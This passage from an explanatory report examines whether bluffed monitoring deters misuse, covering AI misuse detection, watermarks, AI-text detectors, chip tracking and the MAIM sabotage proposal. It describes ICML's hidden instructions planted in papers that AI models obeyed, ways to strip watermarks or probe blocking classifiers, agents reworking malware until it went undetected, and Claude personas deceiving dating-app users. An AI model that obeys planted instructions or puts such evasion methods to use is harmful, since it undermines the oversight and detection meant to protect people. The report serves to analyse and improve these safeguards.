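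In online discussions, users seemed to feel less safe, and some operators left the business. The agency wanted this kind of doubt, but the doubt did not lead to a lasting fall in attacks. The fake sites were part of a larger campaign, so their own effect could have been anywhere from zero to a useful share of the campaign's total effect.

### Why some claims outlasted their exposure

The four cases differ in how easily a violator could check the claim and in what stood behind it.

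| Case | How a violator could test the claim | What the violator risked | What stayed secret | Real enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector vans | Watch without a license and wait | A fine of up to £1,000 | Number and use of vans | Letters and millions of visits |
| Bomb detectors | Carry a weapon through a checkpoint | Prison or death | Little, once scientists opened the devices | Guards who searched less because of the wand |
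| Voice risk analysis | Lie on one claim and wait | Loss of benefits or prosecution | How the software scored voices | Ordinary checks on claims |
| Fake attack sites | Register, and perhaps identify oneself to police | A police visit or prosecution | Number and names of the other sites | Seizures, arrests and working traps |

Real enforcement is probably the main reason some bluffs kept working while others collapsed. Television owners who stopped believing in the vans could still expect a letter and then a visitor, and booter customers knew that police did seize sites. The checkpoints relied on the fake detectors to find bombs, so little enforcement remained once the detectors failed.

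People try harder to find out the truth when the stakes are high. Someone who could save £180 has little reason to study detector vans, but an armed group planning a bombing will want to know exactly what a checkpoint can find. High stakes also attract investigators. Journalists and prosecutors investigated the bomb detectors because people were dying, while a campaign blogger with a grievance was the one who kept asking about television licenses.

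Secrecy protected the BBC's detector vans for longer than it protected the ADE 651, a fake bomb detector. The BBC could withhold its figures under a legal exemption, but anyone who obtained an ADE 651 could take it apart. A bluff about the amount of monitoring can survive a partial leak, because the public may assume that the undisclosed part is more impressive. But one fair test of a device that cannot work discredits every copy of it.

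In Iraq and Thailand, the people in charge went on believing in the devices, or acting as if they did, even after tests showed that they did not work. They had spent public money on the devices and in some cases staked their reputations on them. Different audiences therefore learn that a device is fake at different times. Attackers may have learned first and the public next, while the guards at the checkpoint learned last or had no power to act on what they knew.

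### The bluffs that nobody exposed

These cases are known because someone discovered the bluff. A bluff that still works looks like honest monitoring to outsiders, so it appears in no list of bluffs. If 100 organizations exaggerated their monitoring and journalists exposed five, a reader who knew only those five might conclude that bluffs always come to light, although 95 had not.

The exposed cases were also unusually open to scrutiny. Three of the four involved public bodies in a country with a freedom of information law, an active press and auditors who publish their findings. In the fourth, British courts tried the sellers. A private employer that falsely claims to read every email faces none of this. Its bluff could last until a former employee talks, and even then, perhaps no one outside the company would hear of it.

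Some failures are also missing from the known cases. Violators who find a profitable gap in monitoring may keep it to themselves, so a bluff may have stopped working on the people it was meant to deter while the monitor and the public still believe in it. These cases are therefore a good guide to how bluffs are exposed, but they cannot be used to estimate how often bluffs succeed or how long they usually last.

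## What is claimed and known about AI misuse detection and watermarks

AI companies regularly publish accounts of the misuse they have caught, but outsiders have few ways to learn what the companies miss. Watermarks and AI-text detectors are easier for outsiders to check, and independent tests exist for some of them.

### How providers look for misuse

Providers combine account screening, classifiers and human investigation. Account screening checks where the traffic comes from, how the customer pays and whether the login uses the same equipment as banned accounts. Classifiers, models trained to recognize forbidden content, can block a request immediately or flag the account for review. Investigators then piece together what an account or group of accounts has been doing over weeks.

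A fraud case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) illustrates why classifiers are not enough. A studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps on which about three in four profiles were Claude posing as a person. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these fake personas talked to at least 25,000 real people. Customers were paying to talk to a machine advertised as human, but each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, so the fraud was visible only to someone looking at the whole operation.

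Classifiers also let some worrying work through by design. Anthropic's biological classifier did little to stop two researchers who used Claude to study and redesign toxins. The company had built it to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and toxin research can also lead to painkillers. Anthropic eventually banned the accounts because they came from a region where it does not offer Claude, not because of the toxin work.

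### What the threat reports disclose

OpenAI published several threat reports in 2026. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February) contains case studies of romance scams and covert influence campaigns. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June) describes two clusters of banned accounts that probably originated in China. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October) covers one Russian and one Iranian campaign.

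In the Russian case, the operators set up a fake research center in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that they recruited local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Much of what the center published was these employees' own research, so ChatGPT accounts revealed only part of the operation.

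Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 16, 2026) covers misuse of Gemini and other companies' tools. It describes attackers moving from simple prompts to groups of autonomous AI agents. Anthropic's September report covers seven kinds of harm, from cyberattacks to weapons development, over about eight months. The company says it chose the most notable and novel cases, which "aren't typical misuse".

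Companies can only describe misuse they noticed, so all these cases are ones they detected. Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, warned that undetected cases may differ systematically from detected ones, which would bias any conclusion drawn from the published cases. They also noted that no third party had verified that AI companies would catch particular misuses. Sastry worked at OpenAI at the time, so the criticism came partly from inside the industry.

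Each provider also sees only what happens on its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that offenders increasingly use several models. The dating studio used Claude for conversation, a second company's model to suggest replies for its human workers, and a third model for pictures.

Anthropic made one systematic search, covering 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states. It found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A search like this is better evidence of how common misuse is than a selection of striking cases. But it covers only activity that Anthropic could link to those institutions, so it would miss users who hid the connection well.

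### Why ban counts cannot give a detection rate

Anthropic reports that it banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (*Platform Security*, 2025), 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2025), and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2026). The 2026 figure is more than 16 times the figure for a year earlier.

This increase could mean more misuse, better detection or more users. It could also reflect the resellers who open thousands of throwaway accounts to get around Anthropic's regional limits, since the 2026 page explicitly covers violations of those limits and the 2025 page mentions only the usage policy. The total also doesn't measure the share of violators caught. There were 22.8 million violating accounts if the company caught half of them, and 228 million if it caught 5%.

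Changes in the kind of misuse are hard to interpret for the same reason. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The share they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of their study year to 56% in the second. They think attackers are doing more dangerous work with AI, but acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also selected accounts with enough detail to classify, which may overrepresent busier offenders.

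Appeals don't reveal how many of Anthropic's bans were mistaken, because about 97% of bans in the second half of 2024 led to no appeal. Anthropic received 36,000 appeals in that period and reversed 1,500 bans, about 4% of the appeals. A fraudster with a hundred accounts has little reason to appeal, but an innocent user may not appeal either and just switch to another company.

A provider could estimate its detection rate by having outsiders plant harmless test violations, or by comparing two detection methods that work independently. Suppose a classifier flags 600 violating accounts, and investigators who don't know which ones it flagged find 100. If the classifier also flagged 30 of those 100, it seems to catch about 30% of violating accounts, which implies a total of about 2,000. This method overstates the detection rate if the classifier and the investigators tend to find the same careless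 offenders, because their lists then overlap more than they would by chance. An outside auditor could still learn far more from those three counts than from a total of 11.4 million.

### Why bans deter so little

Even a high detection rate deters little if the penalty is small. Suppose misuse earns an offender $100, and a ban costs them the $20 it takes to open a new account. To deter the offender, the detection rate would have to be 100/20, or 500%, so even perfect detection would not be enough. If the provider acts before the misuse pays off, the offender loses the gain too, and the required rate falls to 100/120, or 83%. Blocking a request can therefore deter more than banning the account a week later.

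Some banned users come back. OpenAI's October 2025 report describes the return of an influence operation that probably originated in Russia. Anthropic found that a reseller was using one account as a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who could presumably switch to another relay after a ban. Some attackers use stolen access keys, and cutting off a stolen key mainly inconveniences its owner.

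Safeguards do change how some of these people behave. In May 2026, Anthropic discovered a researcher outside the United States who had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher used only two of the company's weaker models for this, because the classifiers on its stronger models block such work. Anthropic takes this as evidence that its safeguards push researchers toward models that help them less.

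This resembles restrictive deterrence, but the researcher was avoiding a real block, so the case doesn't show that a claim of detection alone would have worked. Anthropic also can't observe people who moved to another company's model, so it could be seeing only the least determined of the displaced users.

Anthropic concludes that the most advanced biological capabilities can be offered safely only through programs for verified users. Such programs would also make a ban a more serious penalty, because a banned scientist could not easily return under another name.

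### The account behind the Tumbler Ridge attack

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two family members at home and then five children and a teacher at a local school, according to DW. The attacker then died by suicide. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

OpenAI's vice president of global policy confirmed the ban in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system had detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether it broke the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account in June 2025 but did not refer it to the police, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". Only after the attacker's name became public did the company discover a second account, which its system for spotting returning violators had missed.

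OpenAI has since relaxed its criteria so that a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before it refers a case. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account today. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town for not alerting the police.

British Columbia sued OpenAI in a US federal court in September 2026. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reports the province's allegation that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the police and the company's leadership refused. No court has tested this allegation. The province also says OpenAI refused to hand over the conversations, so outsiders cannot judge how clear the warning was.

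The detection in this case was real, but it led only to a ban, which the attacker got around with a new account. The monitoring would have been a bluff only if OpenAI had relied on users expecting more than a ban. Deterrence may not have been possible anyway, since someone prepared to die has little to fear from later punishment. A referral would have given the police a chance to intervene before the attack, though nobody can know whether they would have succeeded.

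Lowering the threshold for referring users to the police harms innocent users. Suppose one user in a million is planning an attack, and reviewers refer every such user but also one in 100,000 harmless users. The police would then receive ten false reports for every true one. Many of the false reports would be about people who write violent fiction or confide dark thoughts, and some of these people might stop asking for help if they expected a visit from the police.

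### How a statistical text watermark works

A watermark identifies what a model wrote instead of who used it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues published a simple version for text in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Leaving aside that models work with fragments of words, it goes like this:

1. The developer chooses a secret key.
2. Before the model picks each word, a program combines the key with the previous word and uses the result to sort the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half. The sorting looks random and changes with every previous word.
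3. The program slightly raises the scores of the green words, and the model picks a word as usual.
4. Later, a detector with the same key repeats the sorting for each word of a text and counts the green ones.

Suppose "cold" and "chilly" fit a sentence equally well, and "chilly" is green. Without the watermark, the model picks each half the time. If the program doubles the weight of green words, the model picks "chilly" two times in three.

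In a 300-word text with a choice like this at every word, the model would produce about 200 green words, while a human writer, who doesn't know the key, would produce about 150. A human would reach 200 by luck only about once in 250 million texts, so a text with that many is almost certainly the model's. In a 30-word text, the model would produce about 20 green words, but a human would reach 20 by luck about 5% of the time, which is far too often to justify accusing anyone.

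Real text carries a weaker signal because the model has no choice about many of the words. After "the United States of," nearly every model will write "America," whatever color that word is. This also makes lists of facts and computer code harder to mark. Clifford considered watermarks most promising for images and music, where small changes are harder to notice.

### How far watermarks reach

Google's watermark, SynthID, covers text, images, audio and video. Its text version chooses words by a more elaborate method, but the detector also looks for a statistical pattern that depends on a key. Dathathri and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the text version on nearly 20 million Gemini responses and reported in *Nature* in 2024 that users rated marked and unmarked answers about equally. By November 2025, Google had marked more than 20 billion pieces of content with SynthID. Like the ban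 totals, this figure has no denominator, so nobody knows what share of the world's AI-generated content it represents.

Content credentials are a digitally signed record, attached to a file, of how someone made or edited it. Adobe, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI all support the standard, but the record helps viewers only if websites keep and display it. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with content credentials to eight social platforms, and only YouTube gave users any sign that it wasn't real.

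Any watermark can be lost in ordinary handling or removed on purpose. Claims about watermarks are therefore strongest for users who aren't trying to hide anything.

Two laws now push providers toward marking AI-generated content. The EU's AI Act requires them to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form. It set a starting date of August 2, 2026, although the European Commission had proposed more time for systems already on the market. California's AI Transparency Act, delayed to the same date, applies to generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. It covers images, video and audio but not text, and it requires providers to offer a free detection tool.

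Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what these laws can achieve. A user who controls the software can leave out the step that adds the mark, just as Clifford says users can disable content filters by changing a few lines of code. If half of all fake articles came from unmarked models, a detector that recognized 90% of marked text would find only 45% of the fakes. It would find an even smaller share of the fakes written by professional propagandists, because they have the most reason to choose an unmarked model.

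Announcing a watermark might mostly make people switch tools. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that OpenAI had built a text watermark and not released it. In a survey OpenAI had commissioned, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it watermarked its text and a rival did not. Survey answers are weak evidence of behavior, and some respondents may have feared false accusations rather than wanted to cheat. Still, a company that is the only one to watermark its text may lose customers without reducing how often people pass off AI writing as their own.

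### AI-text detectors in education

Most schools and universities have no watermark to look for, so they use detectors that estimate from a text's style whether a model wrote it. Turnitin, whose software many universities use, has claimed that its detector wrongly flags fewer than 1% of documents. One of its executives acknowledged in 2023 that the company lets about 15% of AI writing through to keep that rate low.

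Independent tests have given very different results. Weber-Wulff and colleagues tested 14 detectors in 2023, and all scored below 80% accuracy. OpenAI withdrew its detector that year because of its low accuracy. But Jabarian and Imas (2025) found that the best commercial detector they tested made almost no errors in either direction on medium-length and long passages. The early failures therefore don't show how well the best current tools work, although a teacher may not know whether the school has bought one of them. Advertising isn't a reliable way to tell, as the US Federal Trade Commission's order against one seller, Workado, illustrates.

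Even a small error rate harms many people when a university checks every essay. Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's AI detector in 2023, noting that a 1% error rate would have meant about 750 false accusations among the 75,000 papers it had submitted the previous year. A student cannot easily disprove such an accusation, because the detector gives a score but no source to check.

Detectors make more errors with some groups of writers than with others. In 2023, Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly attributed 61% of these essays to AI, but they made few such mistakes with essays by American eighth graders.

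False accusations also weaken deterrence, which the basic deterrence rule leaves out. If the detector flags a share *f* of honest essays, an honest student also faces an expected penalty of *f* × *s*. Cheating stops paying only when

(*p* − *f*) × *s* > *g*.

Suppose a student gains 10 by cheating, the sanction for being flagged is 100, and a detector catches 70% of AI-written essays. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, cheating raises the student's expected penalty by 69, far more than the gain. With a rate of 61%, it raises the penalty by only 9, so a student who believes those figures does slightly better by cheating. A detector with the higher false-alarm rate for non-native speakers would punish them more while deterring them less.

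The clearest evidence on whether banning AI writing changes behavior comes from peer review, in which researchers judge each other's papers. In late 2023, the American Association for Cancer Research banned its reviewers from using language models. A later analysis with the detector Pangram found that AI-generated text in their reports fell by half after the ban, then more than doubled by early 2024 and kept rising. The association was not screening reviews at the time, so reviewers who ignored the ban faced no consequences. The pattern resembles that of British drunk driving after 1967, but it played out over months. The spread of better chatbots in the same period probably contributed to the rise.

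### Hidden instructions at a machine learning conference

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) went further in 2026 and caught reviewers who broke its rules. It barred some reviewers from using AI and let others use it to understand papers and polish their reviews. Reviewers who strongly preferred the permissive policy were not required to follow the strict one. ICML's *LLM Policy* warned that violators could have their own papers rejected without review.

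*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains how the organizers enforced the strict policy. They added an instruction to each submitted paper, hidden from people but readable by an AI model, to include two particular phrases in the review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was less than one in ten billion. In tests before the deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time.

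The organizers found violations in 795 reviews by 506 people after a human checked every case. They deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of the reviewers, who were reviewing as part of submitting their own work. Some reviewers wrote in to admit their violations. The 795 reviews were about 1% of the total, so an ordinary detector with a 1% false-alarm rate could have flagged about as many even if everyone had been honest. Agarwal and colleagues estimated a one in 10,000 chance of even one false match among all the reviews under the strict policy.

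But even with accurate detection, rejecting a paper also punishes coauthors, who may have known nothing about how a colleague wrote a review.

The 506 reviewers who were caught had promised not to use AI, the conference had announced the penalty, and the hidden instructions were public knowledge for almost the whole review period. If an AI-written review saves five hours and a rejected paper wastes 500, the deterrence threshold is a 1% chance of being caught, so a reviewer who knew about the instructions had a strong reason to be careful. Most of those caught had probably not heard of them.

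No one knows how many reviewers obeyed because they feared detection. ICML randomly assigned some reviewers to the two policies as an experiment, so comparing their reviews might give an estimate. The total of 795 does not measure AI use, because Agarwal and colleagues say the method is easy to circumvent and may catch only the most careless reviewers.

ICLR, another large conference, allows disclosed AI use and rejects papers that use AI extensively without disclosing it. The company that develops and sells the Pangram detector estimated in November 2025 that about 21% of ICLR's reviews were written entirely by AI. This estimate and ICML's 1% figure come from methods that measure different things, and ICML counted only reviewers under its strict policy, so the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of ICML's ban.

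### Which claims users can test cheaply

A bluff should fail sooner when testing is cheap and the monitor can't see it, especially if the testers share their results.

| Tool | How a user can test it | Can the monitor see the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Public AI-text detector | Paste in a text and read the score | The seller can, but the school usually cannot |
| Watermark with a public detector | Upload a file and read the result | The detector's owner can, but the intended audience cannot |
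| Classifier that blocks requests | Send a request and see whether the model answers | Yes |
| Silent review of accounts | Misuse the service and wait | Yes, if the review works |
| Watermark with a private detector | No direct way | Not applicable |

Exaggerated claims about AI-text detectors will probably be the first to stop deterring misuse, because students can safely check an essay in seconds before handing it in and compare scores with classmates. Schools that use a detector that students can't use are somewhat better protected, but students still learn from each other who got caught.

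Public watermark detectors are just as easy to test. California's requirement for a free detection tool therefore makes it hard to keep up a false claim about watermarks, but it also gives people who want to hide AI use the same information as everyone else. A company that keeps its detector private could bluff for longer, but a working watermark would deter less because teachers and editors could not check for it themselves.

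Users can learn what a blocking classifier misses by testing it one request at a time, but each test leaves a record that could contribute to a ban. This risk should deter people who value their accounts more than it deters people who buy access from a reseller. AI can also do the testing. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware, then rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. A group that automated its tests of a provider's classifiers in the same way could get through the 21 undetected violations in the earlier learning example within minutes.

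Silent account review is the hardest of these tools for violators to test. Someone who misuses a service for a month without consequences can't tell whether the provider missed it, is still collecting evidence or has passed the account to a reviewer, as happened in the Tumbler Ridge case before the ban. So a bluff about silent review could last for years, particularly if the provider bans enough accounts to keep violators unsure.

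## Tracking AI chips and computing power

A company that trains AI models on its own chips has no outside provider to review its account, so governments that want to know what it is doing have to track the hardware instead. Tracking hardware is easier in one respect, because a handful of manufacturers make almost all advanced AI chips and a leading model needs tens of thousands of them.

### What each method can see

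A chip soon becomes hard to trace through sales records. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, supplies server manufacturers, whose machines may change hands several times before anyone switches them on. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told US senators in December 2026 that smuggled chips had come from "our customers' customers' customer," according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

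Cloud companies can check who rents their chips. Faisal (2026) reports in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* that Nvidia now asks neoclouds, which buy its chips to rent them out, for their customer lists. A banned buyer can rent through a shell company, so the usefulness of a list depends on how well each name is checked.

An inspector can count the machines at a site, including those still in boxes, but only if the owner cooperates. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said that servers often stay boxed for weeks or months. When Nvidia tried to inspect shipments to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, it suspected that Megaspeed did not want all the boxes checked. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

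Large data centers can also be detected by their size. An Nvidia H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, or roughly twice that with its share of the server and cooling. A site with 100,000 of them therefore needs about 140 megawatts, and satellites can photograph its cooling equipment and power lines. A site with 1,000 chips needs only 1.4 megawatts and could fit inside an ordinary warehouse. Satellite photographs don't show what the chips are computing, even at the large site.

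### Locating a chip by signal delay

US lawmakers have argued most about a method that locates chips by message delay. TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China* describes the basic design, in which the chip exchanges messages with a distant server over a secure channel and the server estimates the chip's location from the round-trip time.

Light in optical fiber travels about 200 km per millisecond. If a reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sent its request, the signal traveled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 km away. The greatest possible distance in kilometers is 100 times the round-trip time in milliseconds. The real distance is usually much shorter, because cables take detours and computers need time to respond.

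The owner of a chip can slow its replies but cannot make a signal travel faster than light. A quick reply therefore proves that the chip is near the server that contacted it, but a slow reply could come from a chip at any distance. For example, a server in Singapore could check the location of chips in a data center in nearby southern Malaysia. The closest large piece of Chinese territory, the island of Hainan, is about 2,000 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. A reply within 10 milliseconds would rule out China with a wide margin for error. In Hanoi, about 130 km from the Chinese border, the reply would have to arrive within 1.3 milliseconds to rule out China.

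Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that delay-based location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Reaching that accuracy would require a server close to the chip and almost no processing delay, because a signal travels 20 miles and back in a third of a millisecond. Country-level checks are much less demanding. Developers have demonstrated delay-based checks on H100s, according to Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026).

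The chip also has to prove its identity by signing each reply with a secret key stored inside it. Otherwise, a laptop next to the server could answer in its place. A smuggler could not hide a chip in Shenzhen by relaying the question through a computer in Singapore, because the signal would still have to travel to China and back. The smuggler would have to extract the key from the chip or keep the chip offline.

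Keeping a smuggled chip offline is much easier, and the monitor must then work out why it isn't responding. A silent chip might be smuggled, but it might also be broken, retired or still in its box. Suppose that 2% of 100,000 honestly owned chips are silent, along with 200 smuggled ones. The monitor then has 2,200 silent chips to investigate, and only one in 11 is smuggled. Without inspectors to follow up, the location check would detect a problem but lead to no action.

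### What was in place by December 2026

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| US licenses for exporting advanced chips to China | In force since October 2022 |
| US licenses for exporting them to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil | Required by rules issued in November 2026 |
| US limits on renting chips abroad to Chinese firms | In force since November 19, with a grace period to February 17, 2027 |
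| Nvidia's location software, Fleet Intelligence | Running on more than 100,000 chips; Nvidia will require it of neoclouds outside the US but has given no start date |
| Trackers hidden in shipments | Used in some shipments, according to press reports |
| Location tracking under the Chip Security Act | Proposed, not yet law |

The rental limit applies to overseas data centers that supply Chinese firms with more than 12 million points of processing performance on the scale that US export rules use. An H100 scores about 15,800 points, so the limit is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. The US export control agency says the rules should stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by renting computers in third countries (quoted in Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). A location check cannot enforce this limit because the chips are where they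 should be, so enforcement depends on knowing who the customers are.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software estimates a chip's location from server data and communication delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia says the software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. The 100,000 chips it covers are a small share of the millions Nvidia has sold. They are probably also the wrong ones to watch, since the software began as a voluntary service and smugglers had no reason to sign up. Requiring foreign neoclouds to use it should help more than increasing the number of chips covered.

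The Chip Security Act would go further. As drafted, it would let companies verify chips' locations through inspections, their own attestations or signals from the chips. Attestations are the weakest of these because a dishonest company can sign a false one. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft excluded consumer hardware and did not require a "kill switch" that could disable a chip remotely. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on December 3, 2026, to attach the act to the annual defense bill.

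### A chip maker that played down its abilities

Lawmakers said that tracking was possible, but the industry made it sound harder than it probably was, which is the opposite of a monitoring bluff. HotHardware's *US Bill Aims To Crack Down On Smuggling NVIDIA's AI Chips* quotes an earlier Nvidia statement that it "cannot track products after they are sold," although that statement was about secondhand Jetson modules, not data-center chips. In March 2026, a trade association that includes Nvidia called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible."

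Nvidia's representatives gave a different answer in private, according to Bill Foster, a physicist and congressman who co-sponsored the bill. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports his account that their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. Both answers could be partly true, since a method can work in testing and still fail across millions of chips.

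The inspection game helps explain the reluctance. Its inspector earns a reward for every violation caught, but a chip maker that catches a smuggler may lose a customer. The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track* reports that Huang said in May 2025 there was "no evidence" that anyone was smuggling Nvidia's AI chips to China. He told the Senate the opposite in December 2026. A smuggler who listened to Nvidia between the two statements would have had good reason to think the true detection rate was low.

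### What smuggling cases reveal about detection

Prosecutors have nevertheless caught several large operations:

- In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, a case against a network accused of exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.
- In March 2026, it charged three people with diverting servers to China in a scheme involving $2.5 billion of sales.
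- In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people over 130 advanced servers. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that they called a senior manager at Nvidia the "central figure."
- On December 8, 2026, the Justice Department unsealed an indictment alleging that a Chinese executive diverted servers on behalf of Megaspeed, according to PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026).

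Calculating a detection rate from these cases requires an estimate of all smuggling. In 2025, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000.

If each chip cost roughly $40,000, including its share of the server, the Gatekeeper network handled about 4,000 chips, or 3% of that central estimate. The servers in the March 2026 case held about 62,500, or 45%. One indictment can therefore greatly raise the apparent detection rate. The comparison is loose, because the alleged sales continued beyond 2024, not every server necessarily reached China, and nobody knows the total for later years. Still, it suggests the lowest estimates of smuggling are too low.

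Detecting a high share of smuggled chips would also not mean detecting a high share of smugglers. If one network moves 60,000 chips and 100 small ones move 800 each, catching only the large network detects 43% of the chips but less than 1% of the smugglers. A small smuggler deciding whether to continue should care about the share of smugglers caught.

In the March 2026 indictment, prosecutors also allege that smugglers bluffed inspectors by setting up nonworking replicas of servers after the real ones had gone to China. An inspector who only counted boxes or metal cases would have found nothing wrong. Requiring a signed reply from each chip would have exposed the replicas, so location software and physical inspection work much better together.

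Several of the accused worked in the industry. A manager at a chip maker is likely to know whether the company can find a diverted server. An exaggerated public claim about tracking might frighten an inexperienced outsider, but it would be least effective at deterring the people best placed to divert chips in bulk.

### Whether publicized trackers deter smugglers

Reuters reported in August 2025 that US officials had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they considered at high risk of diversion. Some trackers were on the shipping boxes, and others were inside the packaging or the servers themselves. The officials used them to detect diversion and build criminal cases, not to deter people. Reuters did not say what share of shipments carried trackers.

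Smugglers already knew about the trackers. Two people who resold restricted chips in China told Reuters that they regularly searched shipments for them. In a US criminal case filed that month, court papers quoted a message telling an accomplice to look carefully for one. This resembles restrictive deterrence, since the smugglers kept smuggling but became more careful. Searching a server takes perhaps an hour, which is little effort for a machine worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

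A tracker deters a smuggler more if the police can arrest him. In an invented example, a smuggler buys a server for $300,000 and can sell it in China for $450,000. If American police cannot arrest him, he loses only the server when a shipment is intercepted, so smuggling is profitable on average unless the chance of interception exceeds 150/450, or a third. For a smuggler living in Texas who would give $3 million to stay out of prison, the threshold is 150/3,450, or about 4%. A claim that hidden trackers are common could therefore deter the Texan even if he thought it was probably false.

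Smugglers can test such a claim with each shipment, but the results are slow and unreliable. A server that arrives safely might have no tracker, or investigators might be following it to find the buyer and could make an arrest a year later. Like silent review of AI accounts, a hidden tracker leaves violators unsure what to conclude from an uneventful month. They can learn more easily from a chip's visible failure to answer a location check. If a smuggler takes one chip to China, switches it on and hears nothing for months, he can try 100 more.

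No study has measured whether smuggling fell after the report on trackers. The Taiwanese case gives some reason to doubt that it did, because that scheme probably took place after the report appeared. The servers involved used a chip that reached customers only in the second half of 2025. But one scheme cannot show how many others the report discouraged.

The Chinese government reacted to the idea of tracking although no one had shown that it was happening. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, and cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The H20's lawful buyers had no smuggling to hide, but they had a new reason to worry about what else a tracked chip might report. A false claim of tracking could likewise reduce a chip maker's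 legitimate sales while experienced smugglers ignored it.

### Deterring a rival government

A government that wants to build a dangerous AI system is much harder to deter than a smuggler. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, proposes deterring governments with the threat of sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

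Under MAIM, the United States and China would each watch for AI projects that could upset the balance of power. If either found such a project in the other country, it would sabotage the project, starting with covert interference and escalating to cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centers and threats to other assets. Each government would expect the other to stop its bid for dominance before it succeeded, so neither would try. MAIM depends on detection, because a government cannot sabotage a project it does not know about.

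*Refining MAIM* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that favors halting the development of superhuman AI, argues that nobody can monitor the red lines in this plan. Hendrycks's example of a red line was a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. But laboratories hand over research to AI in small steps, and no single step clearly crosses the line. A model built for ordinary programming may also turn out to be good at AI research, which can surprise even its developers. An intelligence service would have to notice the change from abroad and respond before the automated research produced results.

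On timing, Hendrycks had written that such a project "would likely take months and be discernible and disruptable through sabotage." The original strategy also says that the threat of sabotage gives governments leverage to demand inspections, so they don't have to rely on spies alone. MIRI calls this circular because the threat requires a red line that governments can monitor, but they can monitor it only after using the threat to obtain inspections. Hendrycks defended the approach again later in 2025 in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, an essay written with Adam Khoja.

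The circularity is serious but not complete, because a government can learn something without inspections, from satellite images, electricity use, chip purchases and people inside the projects. That evidence might justify demanding a closer look at a particular data center, but it would rarely be enough for the government to tell automated AI research from other heavy computing in the same building, a distinction MAIM depends on.

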